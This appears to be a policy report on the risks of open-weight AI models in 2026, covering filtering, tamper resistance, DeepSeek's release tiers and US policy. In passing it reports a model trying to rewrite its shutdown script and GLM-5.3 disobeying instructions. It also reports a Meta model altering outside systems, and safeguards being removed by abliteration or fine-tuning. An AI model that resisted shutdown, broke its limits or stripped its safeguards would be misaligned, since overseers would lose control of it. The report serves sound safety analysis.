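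Project Glasswing and similar programmes help developers find and repair flaws faster, but each repair to open-source code can also reveal the flaw to attackers. The repairs are still necessary because attackers might find the same flaws without them. Epoch AI therefore wants developers to ship updates sooner. It also suggests that they avoid repairing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. The drawback is that one of the flaws would stay open for longer.

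Faster updates give a browser maker less time to check that a repair works, and a hospital less time to check that the update won't break its other software. Browsers update themselves on most computers, but many of the programs that run factories and hospitals don't, so attackers can keep using old flaws in them for much longer.

### Nathan Lambert's reply

On 6 October, six weeks after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert of AI2 argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that the warnings about such models had been exaggerated. He accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that caused the alarm over Mythos, but saw "little public evidence that much has changed" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

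He went further and claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had accidentally released Mythos itself in April. He thought attacks would have accelerated but not reached a completely new level of danger. In his view, people who warned about open-weight models had made a testable prediction, and it looked likely to be wrong.

Some of the warnings were dramatic. Lambert cites Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Six quiet weeks count against Wiblin's prediction much more than against Anthropic's, because Anthropic gave no timeframe or likelihood.

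We also can't infer from a quiet September what would have happened after a leak in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, Glasswing's partners had been finding and repairing flaws for more than four months. If those repairs helped, attacks would have been rarer in the autumn than straight after an April leak. Lambert's evidence therefore fits the view that controlled access worked as well as it fits his claim that Mythos was never that dangerous.

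### What six weeks of silence can show

Some harms would have been obvious whichever model criminals had used. If they had shut down a country's power grid or most of its banks, the public would have known within hours. No such disaster happened, which is strong evidence against the worst predictions for those six weeks.

It is weaker evidence about theft, extortion and spying. A company may not notice an intruder for months, and may not tell the public when it does. Spy agencies try to keep their successes secret permanently. Attackers also need time to get the hardware, set up a model as large as GLM-5.3 and learn what it can do.

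Suppose attackers used GLM-5.3 in five serious attacks during those six weeks. If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public in that time, and investigators could name the model in one in five public cases, each would have a 10% chance of being publicly linked to GLM-5.3. The chance that none of the five would be linked is 59% (0.9 to the power of 5). With 50 attacks, it would be about 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Lambert's evidence makes a large wave of attacks unlikely without ruling out a few serious ones.

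### How investigators identify the model

Investigators can often tell from an attack's speed and volume that it was automated, but identifying the model behind it is much harder. Hugging Face learned which models had broken into its systems in July only when OpenAI confirmed that they were its own.

When an attacker runs GLM-5.3 privately, no AI company has records of the attack to check. Investigators would have to find a copy of the model on a seized server, notes or instructions the attacker left behind, or someone willing to talk. If attackers avoid relying heavily on closed models, as Saxe expects in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), public reports will overstate how often attacks use closed models relative to open-weight ones.

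Attackers can also rent a model with its refusals removed, which developers call "abliterated". The links published with *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) include two companies that sell access to such models. These services have legitimate uses in security work. A criminal who uses one doesn't need expensive chips, but has less privacy than a gang running its own server, because the company could keep records.

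### Real attacks in 2026

Public evidence that attackers use open-weight models is limited. 日本時事新聞 mentions a reported case in which attackers took over someone's cloud computers and ran an open-weight model on them at the victim's expense. The high price of chips may therefore deter criminals less than it deters honest users.

Axios reports that in August the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That was before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and the attack may not have involved an open-weight model, since an open-source agent can use a closed model. Saxe notes that CrowdStrike and Google have documented attackers using AI to write malware and short programs for particular operations. This shows that attackers find AI useful, but not that they needed open weights.

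Two weeks after Lambert's article, so many serious flaws came to light that people started calling the month "Black October". The flaws included two in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites use, and others in GitLab, where programmers store and share code. The Wall Street Journal reported that emergency security teams were struggling to keep up. On 29 October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions.

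These events show that AI was making computer security less stable, but they provide little evidence about open-weight models. The researchers who reported the PHP flaws had found them with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. Attackers broke into decoy servers through those flaws, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass attacks by 26 October. As for Binance, Lambert points out that thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them.

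When Lambert reconsidered his argument on 30 October, he largely stood by it but was "nervous about it". He thought "fine" was too mild a word for people who had not expected a period of turbulence. He still saw a large difference between technology companies having to work very hard and public infrastructure going down. On the Firefox study, he noted that finding the flaws is only part of an attack, because an attacker would also have to get people to visit the web page.

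So far, events have supported Lambert over those who predicted immediate disaster. His broader claim, that open-weight models with this ability add only modest risk, is still unproven. It would become more doubtful if investigators tied several major attacks to privately run models, or if attacks rose sharply on the kinds of software that GLM-5.3 is good at exploiting. Investigators could detect such a rise more easily than the use of the model itself, because they would only need to count the attacks.

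States may be a bigger concern than criminals. In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Saxe says states will further train models such as GLM and Kimi into very expensive cyberweapons. States can afford the chips, and the public might not learn of such a weapon for years.

### Defensive uses

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few companies with closed models. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, along with the model. Open-source maintainers could also ask for scans by a GLM model.

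By Z.ai's own count, its model found 2,436 flaws. Some are in the Linux kernel, which most of the world's servers depend on, and some had gone unnoticed for about 40 years. The number repaired matters more than the number found, and many maintainers were already struggling to keep up with Glasswing's reports.

GLM-5.3 is also fairly cheap to use. In the Japanese tests, it cost an average of $3.70 to reach the first stage of an attack, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8, even though GLM-5.3 needed a lot of text. A small firm could use it to check whether a known flaw puts its software at risk, without applying for a vetted-access programme. If the firm has the hardware, it could also do this without sending its code to another company.

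Hugging Face used the older GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack, and Mozilla repaired a Firefox flaw that Epoch AI had found with GLM-5.3. In both cases, skilled people were already looking for the problem. Saxe thinks defenders have the advantage more generally, because there are far more of them, they have more chips, and they can check their software before releasing it. He also observes that a skilled and well-funded team could already break into almost any organisation without AI, so AI may add less to attack than to defence.

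Saxe's argument works best for companies like Mozilla, which can repair a flaw and send the update to everyone. A town council that buys its software has to wait for the supplier to repair it, no matter how many chips the world's defenders own. Attackers also need only one unrepaired flaw, and Saxe doesn't show how quickly the slowest organisations will catch up.

In the meantime, the Japanese institute suggests using test results to help decide which flaws to repair first. Security teams already consider how severe a flaw is and whether attackers are known to use it. The institute would add whether an open-weight model has exploited it. Each team would then check whether it runs the affected software and whether outsiders can reach that software. The institute has not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

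Defenders should also be careful how much freedom they give GLM-5.3. When Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway to get the right answer. It might also break a defender's instruction to inspect a hospital's network without changing anything. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably the model obeys such limits before giving it more access, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its results.

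## Can an open-weight release be made safer?

A developer can make an open-weight release safer, but only with measures that still work once other people have the weights. Filters and account bans work only on the developer's own servers, and simple tricks usually got past the safeguards on GLM-5.3. The developer can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, make the weights harder to retrain, or be more careful about which models it publishes. Keeping dangerous knowledge out looks promising for biology but does little about hacking, where developers can usually only give defenders more time.

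### How training-data filtering works

A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still contain the information. Fine-tuning can quickly recover the answer, because it only has to undo the refusal. Developers can instead filter the training data, removing documents about dangerous subjects before pre-training so that the model never learns what they contain.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data in two steps. A program first searched every document for technical terms linked to biological threats. A small language model then selected which of the documents containing such terms to remove. Most documents never reached the second step, so filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

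Any filter will miss some dangerous documents and remove some harmless ones. Suppose a training dataset has 100 million documents, and 10,000 of them would help someone make a biological weapon. A filter that catches 95% of these leaves 500 behind. If it also wrongly removes 1% of the harmless documents, it deletes about a million of them, and many of those will be about ordinary medicine. A stricter filter would leave fewer dangerous documents, but the resulting model would be less able to answer questions about disease.

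### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The models trained on filtered text did little better than guessing, but did as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

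The researchers then acted as attackers and tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models still substantially resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. *Deep Ignorance* reports that this was more than ten times as much retraining as safeguards added after pre-training could withstand.

Three hundred million tokens is roughly the text of 2,000 long books, so an attacker would have to collect a lot of specialised material. The computing would be much easier. Training usually takes about six calculations per weight for each token, or about 12 billion billion here (6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million). A single H100 chip doing 400 trillion calculations a second would finish in under nine hours. Filtering therefore protects best against people who lack the expertise to find and prepare the right text. A state weapons laboratory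 would probably have both the text and the expertise.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. The filtered models could use the missing facts when the researchers supplied them this way, and a search engine connected to a model can supply them automatically. OpenAI had also filtered dangerous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, but it let the model browse the web in its worst-case test, and the model's results came close to those of o3.

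O'Brien and colleagues also combined filtering with "circuit breaking", which trains a model to produce nonsense when its internal activity resembles the activity that produces a dangerous answer. This helped when the dangerous facts were in the prompt. But no combination they tried withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the facts.

After filtering, an attacker still has to know which facts are missing, find reliable sources and notice when a source is wrong. A novice may struggle with all of this. The result is less certain to hold for the strongest models. GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the harmless biology it has learned.

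### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a finished model from fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) did this by repeatedly attacking their own model during training. In each round, the training program makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how much dangerous ability comes back. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less next time. In simplified form, the program tries to minimise:

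Errors on ordinary tasks + λ × dangerous ability after a simulated attack

The developer uses the number λ (lambda) to set how much weight resistance gets relative to usefulness. If λ is too high, the model becomes hard to corrupt but worse at ordinary work.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2024) later found that small changes to an attack could defeat such defences. Sometimes reordering the training examples was enough. The designers had trained the defences against particular attacks, but a real attacker can try many others. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering lasted much longer than the safeguards added after training that it tested. A likely reason is that those safeguards hide knowledge that is still in the weights.

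Even weak tamper resistance could prevent some accidents. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite research showing that well-meaning users can damage a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss the damage. A company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions isn't trying to defeat its safeguards, so modest resistance might be enough to preserve them.

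It won't do much about people who deliberately remove a model's refusals and share the modified version. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

A developer can leave papers on making a virus more infectious out of the training data and still have a model that writes good software and explains most of medicine. The model would lose some useful knowledge too, since vaccine researchers also need to understand how viruses spread, but most users would never notice.

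Hacking skill is much harder to separate from ordinary programming. To repair a flaw in a program, a model has to understand how an attacker could use that flaw. A developer could remove malware and written guides to known attacks from the training data, but a model that programs well could work out much of what they contain.

An attacker can also get many of the missing facts from the target itself. When GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox, it could read the browser's code and Mozilla's published fixes. O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness when they put dangerous biology information in the prompt, although a hacker doesn't have to search for the right papers.

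Hacking is also easier than biology to teach a model again. An attacker can let the model try thousands of attacks on a practice computer and reward the ones that work, without training it on any dangerous text. Practising biology requires a laboratory, materials and often weeks of waiting for each result.

### DeepSeek's release policy

No technical measure makes every model safe to publish, so developers also need a way to decide which ones to withhold. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its rules for making that decision. The company still intends to publish weights, but TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that it will assess downloadable models separately from those offered through its website and programming interface. A model can therefore be approved for hosted use but not for download.

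DeepSeek tests each model in four areas: hacking, chemistry and biology, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control includes a model copying or improving itself, deceiving people or resisting correction. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek asks in order what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release reduce the risk enough.

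The company then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones, and puts it in one of three tiers for each area:

| Tier | The model's ability in one area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of how close the model is to DeepSeek's "red lines", strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
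| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same kind of analysis, showing a safety margin that DeepSeek has recorded internally, and committee approval |

A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk left after safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and has not promised to publish its full analyses. Outsiders may therefore learn that DeepSeek found a margin, but not how large it was or how the experts estimated it.

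At DeepSeek, an internal ethics committee approves or rejects L2 and L3 releases. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members, from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases. This should make it harder for a product manager to influence a test result, but the product team is still represented on the committee.

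If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, the release doesn't go ahead. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists these possible responses: pausing the release, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous ability.

### Testing without guardrails

Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its hosted service. This matters because people who download the model get it without those filters. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro-0813 model. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of Concordia's tests without filters and 12% of those with filters.

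Testing a model with its filters off is still a weaker test than the one OpenAI gave gpt-oss, because OpenAI also retrained the model to make it more dangerous. If DeepSeek tests only the weights it plans to publish, it will learn what a careless user could do with them, but much less about what a determined attacker could do.

For L2 models, the policy favours safeguards that keep working after release, which should encourage DeepSeek to filter dangerous biology out of its training data. DeepSeek's other measures are weaker. It will forbid harmful uses in its licence, watch for public reports of misuse and accept complaints. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta's licence banned military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. DeepSeek can't recall a model it has released, but it can learn from reports of misuse before it publishes the next one.

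### How the tiers can move

The strongest open-weight model changes every few months, and DeepSeek's tiers change with it. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is slightly better at hacking than any published model, which puts it in L2. If Moonshot then publishes a model that is even better at hacking, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 even though it hasn't changed.

Because this rule compares new models with existing ones, it can let the total risk grow from one release to the next. 程 reports that DeepSeek will record the cumulative contribution to risk as well as each model's marginal contribution. It will also record the likelihood and severity of harm, and how uncertain those estimates are. With these records, the committee could notice a gradual increase in risk and stop it, if it is willing to reject a model for that reason.

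The choice of test can matter as much as the date. By Z.ai's own scores, GLM-5.3 would have been in L3 for hacking if judged by CyberGym, where it narrowly led the closed models, but in L2 if judged by ExploitGym, where it was well behind them. DeepSeek's experts would have to decide which test better reflects what attackers do.

### One model through the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and scores it out of 100 in each area. The numbers here are invented:

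| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 60 | 52 | 75 | L2 |
| Chemistry and biology | 72 | 58 | 70 | L3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 50 | 66 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 31 | 40 | 55 | L1 |

The new model averages 52, barely above the open-weight model's 50 and far below the closed model's 66.5. An overall ranking would make it look fairly unremarkable and hide its strength in biology. DeepSeek can't release the model's manipulation capabilities without also releasing its biology capabilities, so what the company does first depends on the biology result.

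The committee now needs evidence of a safety margin. Suppose it sets its red line at a 50% success rate among novices attempting a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. DeepSeek gives 20 volunteers the model without filters, and six succeed. That is 30%, but with so few volunteers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, so the committee can't be confident that there is any margin. It refuses to publish the weights, although it can still approve the hosted version if its filters work well enough.

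DeepSeek could run a larger trial. If 60 of 200 volunteers succeeded, the plausible range would shrink to about 24% to 37%, and the committee could record a margin. DeepSeek would still have to check that fine-tuning didn't raise the success rate above the threshold.

The model would then have to pass the L2 conditions for hacking. The committee might delay the public release by eight weeks so that security companies could first use the model to find and repair flaws.

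If the larger trial went badly, DeepSeek could try to remove the dangerous biology knowledge from its model. Training the finished model to forget it would be quick, but an attacker could probably restore much of it. Filtering it out of the training data would last longer, but DeepSeek would have to repeat pre-training, the most expensive fix. A developer that expects a model to be strong in biology should therefore filter the data before pre-training begins.

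### Profiling likely attackers

A trial with novices can't show how much the model would help a trained microbiologist. Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposes that they describe the attackers they are worried about before running any tests. The description would cover six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and the time the attacker can spend. Each attribute has several levels, based on research into terrorism, biosecurity and hacking.

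A developer should fine-tune its model as aggressively as it can to find out what a well-funded expert, like the one OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, could do with it. To find out what a patient novice with a laptop could do, the developer should also test whether the released model can guide someone through unfamiliar work over several weeks.

Zhang compares this to the plans medical researchers register before a trial, which make it harder to change the question once the results are in. For instance, a developer that had promised to consider trained microbiologists couldn't quietly rely on a reassuring result from novices.

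The developer would still choose the profiles and decide how to act on the results. Zhang's proposal sets no pass mark, and leaves acceptable risk and staged release to later research. A profile can show which likely attacker a model would help, but the developer needs another rule, such as DeepSeek's, to decide whether to delay or refuse the release. Profiling would make such a rule more reliable, because the committee would know whose abilities the test had measured.

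### Who should have to prove what?

DeepSeek approves an L1 model for release after its usual evaluation because a stronger model is already available. By contrast, Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks sufficiently, and to restrict or withhold it when there is a credible threat of misuse. Access would widen in tiers as the evidence of safety grew stronger.

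Under the proposal, outsiders would also have a larger part in the decision. AI safety institutes and independent experts would assess models and define the thresholds, while governments would put those standards into policy and regulate how people use the models. Developers would still do much of the safety work, but a company's own committee would no longer make the decision alone.

For models slightly weaker than the best open-weight one, this rule would be stricter than DeepSeek's. It would also be harder to satisfy, since current tests are better at finding danger than at proving safety. A regulator that demanded complete proof could block nearly every capable open-weight model, while one that accepted "credible evidence" would still have to decide how much was enough, as DeepSeek's committee does now.

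### Rules that bind only volunteers

DeepSeek wrote its own policy and can rewrite or ignore it. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The strictest rules apply to a developer's best models, which could also attract the most customers.

A careful company also can't control what its competitors release. Transformer reports that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and that within weeks of its release DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models without presenting comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues point out that, across the industry, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

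A voluntary rule can still help. If DeepSeek withholds a model and Moonshot publishes an equally dangerous one ten weeks later, defenders have had ten more weeks to prepare. The length of the delay depends on how far the company that waits is ahead of the others. DeepSeek's rule reflects this, since its strict tiers apply only when a model matches or beats everything people can already download. A voluntary rule helps least when several companies are about to release similar models, which also gives each of them a good excuse not to wait.

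Publishing the rule may also put some pressure on competitors. DeepSeek says each new model card will list the risks the company assessed, summarise the results and explain why it released the model. A hospital choosing between DeepSeek and another supplier could ask the other supplier for the same information. But the lack of a safety report won't deter a criminal from using a model, so pressure from customers can't replace a common standard. It is for governments to decide whether that standard should have legal force.

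### What a delay is worth

A staged release still ends with anyone being able to download the model, but the delay can prevent some hacking attacks if defenders use it to repair their software. Even fast repairs take about 59 days to write and install once the flaws are found, and Z.ai's delay lasted only 11 days. Under its policy, DeepSeek must consider a staged release for L2 models, but published accounts of the policy give no minimum length for the delay.

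Two months would make little difference for biology, because vaccines and better screening of DNA orders can take years. A developer worried about biological weapons therefore has more reason to filter the training data or withhold the weights altogether.

Withholding weights can also hurt users who need to run models themselves. ChinaTechNews points out that users outside China might be able to reach DeepSeek's best models only through its servers, while the models they can run themselves fall behind. A hospital that can't send patient records abroad would then have to use a weaker model.

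For biology, a developer could reduce this drawback by training one model on filtered data and publishing its weights. It could then train a private copy on the missing material and let approved researchers use that copy on its servers. The hospital could run a strong general model itself, and a vaccine laboratory could apply to use the version trained on more material about viruses.

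## How do governments treat open-weight models?

The United States, China and the European Union all let developers publish a model's weights without official approval, so people can download a model before any regulator has examined it. The US government relies mainly on voluntary tests, and reportedly exempts open-weight models from them. China's leaders encourage openness, while officials discuss limits on the most advanced models. The EU has the strictest rules, with binding safety duties for the most capable models, open or closed.

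### American policy before June 2026

In 2024 the US government chose to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. That year, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, studied models with widely available weights and saw both benefits and risks. It found too little evidence either to restrict them or to rule out future restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

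The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more enthusiastic. It let developers choose between open and closed release but promised to create good conditions for open models. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists support for open-source AI alongside removing regulations and evaluating foreign models. The plan set out policy but imposed no duties on developers.

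### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on AI security on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), does not mention open weights. It gives federal agencies tasks and deadlines, but developers can choose whether to take part.

Under the order, agencies build a secret set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can give the government access to such a model for testing up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access.

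The threshold depends only on hacking, so it would not cover a model that was weak at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer might also decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

Other parts of the order deal with defence and would help whichever model an attacker used. Agencies are to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested any to run the clearinghouse in 2027.

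### The unpublished testing framework

Officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies at the White House on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) gives a similar account, citing three people familiar with the policy. Chinese open-weight models are exempt too, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (观察者网, 2026).

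All of this comes from unnamed sources because the government has not released the framework. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the government had no plans to release it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covers in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

The exemption may also be temporary. The Daily Signal (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reports that an exempt model might face review later if its abilities improved sharply.

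The exemption makes practical sense because American open-weight models were well behind the closed frontier in August, so few would have reached the threshold, and a voluntary American programme can't make a Chinese company submit its models. But the exemption leaves out the models for which early testing is most useful, because developers can't correct or withdraw them after release.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a security test in which Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing them would exempt the new model from the government's risk review, although it would make any similar fault harder to correct.

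Early testing can also work for Chinese models when their developers cooperate, as the British and American test of Kimi K3 showed. Its developer, Moonshot, left 11 days between offering hosted access and publishing the weights. A government could ask for such a gap before every major open release, though 11 days would be too short for thorough testing.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House agreement on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms more critically as "police yourselves".

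Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The administration has also considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all publish open-weight models, so the audits might cover how they decide on those releases. None of the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models signed.

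The main American measures differ a lot in legal force:

| Measure | Status | Treatment of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, July 2024 | Advice | Monitor them and prepare to act |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Federal policy | Encourage them |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers | Does not mention them |
| Testing framework, August 2026 | Voluntary and unpublished | Reportedly exempts them |
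| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | May cover some through company audits |

### Licensing by stealth

The June order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Critics think companies may have to seek approval anyway. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the American law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications" and notes that the head of an intelligence agency makes the final decision on which models it covers.

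The fear is reasonable because the June suspension of Anthropic's models showed that the government can hurt a company without a licensing law. Ramkumar reports that executives think skipping the voluntary review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem.

Secrecy makes this worse, since a company can't easily show that it followed rules the public has never seen. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework and develop it openly. Smaller AI companies also worry that officials may quietly be deciding who gets a head start, because the government helps choose the partners with early access (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

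Supporters of open models worry that a review system for closed models will eventually extend to theirs. In July, Lambert (2026) wrote in *6 months to live for open models* that the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model meaningfully better than GLM-5.2. He expected such a model within six months. He thought reviews would take longer for open models than for closed ones, because closed models are easier to secure and their developers have better lobbyists.

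Several models better than GLM-5.2 have appeared since then, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and the government has not banned them. The August framework's exemption also contradicted Lambert's forecast. But the government can easily withdraw an exemption that exists only in an unpublished document, so his worry about how such a system might grow is still sound.

### Why export controls struggle with published weights

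An export control requires a licence to send a controlled item to a foreign country or person. It works best when the government can identify the sender and the recipient, as with a shipment of chips. It can also stop a company from serving foreign customers with a closed model, as it did to Anthropic in June.

Published weights have no single sender, because anyone with a copy can share it. People had downloaded GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times by 2 September 2026. If each download produced one saved copy and governments deleted 99% of them, about 940 would remain. GLM-5.3's weights also came from China, so nobody had to export them from the United States.

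American export rules generally leave out information that anyone can freely obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have required licences worldwide for the weights of the most advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. The Trump administration cancelled the rule two days before it was due to take effect. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) conclude that Washington has had no legal tool for controlling weights since then.

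Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One is the period before publication, when the weights are still on the developer's servers. Another is the supply of chips for training and running large models, which the United States tightened further in November. According to Just Security, such controls can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI when open-weight releases spread innovation around the world.

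Ordinary laws can also apply to the companies that host models. MacCarthy wants to ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that people would have to get these models from a site like Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies have to obey American law. He compares the ban to gun laws, which can make the public safer even though some criminals still get guns.

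The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that such a ban would stop only legitimate American users, because attackers abroad would download the model anyway. Peng is right about a well-equipped gang in a country that ignores the ban, but MacCarthy's ban could still stop less determined people, since most criminals can't afford to run a very large model privately. The ban would work much better if China enforced it too, and MacCarthy suggests using access to the American market as leverage in safety talks with Beijing.

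### Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is one of the most prominent supporters of American open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants more caution. Their dispute predates the models of 2026. In June 2025, Huang told reporters that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei later denied ever saying so.

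Huang joined X on 24 July 2026 and used his first post to share an industry letter supporting open models (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*). He wrote, "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models" (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*).

The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, compares open weights to the open-source software that large technology companies and the US military already use. It argues that American leadership depends more on a strong open ecosystem across the whole economy than on any single frontier model. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories admit developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they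 say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defend distillation as a common technique, and want the government to target unlawful copying without restricting distillation.

Amodei has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, according to 观察者网. The site reports that nearly the whole American technology industry opposed this, and that Anthropic was the most conspicuous company that did not sign the letter. Google and xAI did not sign it either, but OpenAI did.

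The letter and Amodei's proposal are closer than they look, because neither would ban open weights in general. The letter asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, which leaves room for later ones. Under Amodei's proposal, a developer could presumably still publish a model that passed the review. The main disagreement is over whether there is enough evidence to make reviews compulsory. That evidence has grown since NTIA reported in 2024, when no open-weight model could build a complete attack on a browser.

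Both men's companies have money at stake. Lambert accuses Anthropic of seeking government protection for its business, because its complaints about distillation would lead to a ban on most Chinese open-weight models. He adds that closed models are not as safe as Anthropic suggests. People on the chat service Discord got unauthorised access to Mythos during its most limited testing. This weakens the case for relying on closed models, but Anthropic could at least cut off their access once it found out.

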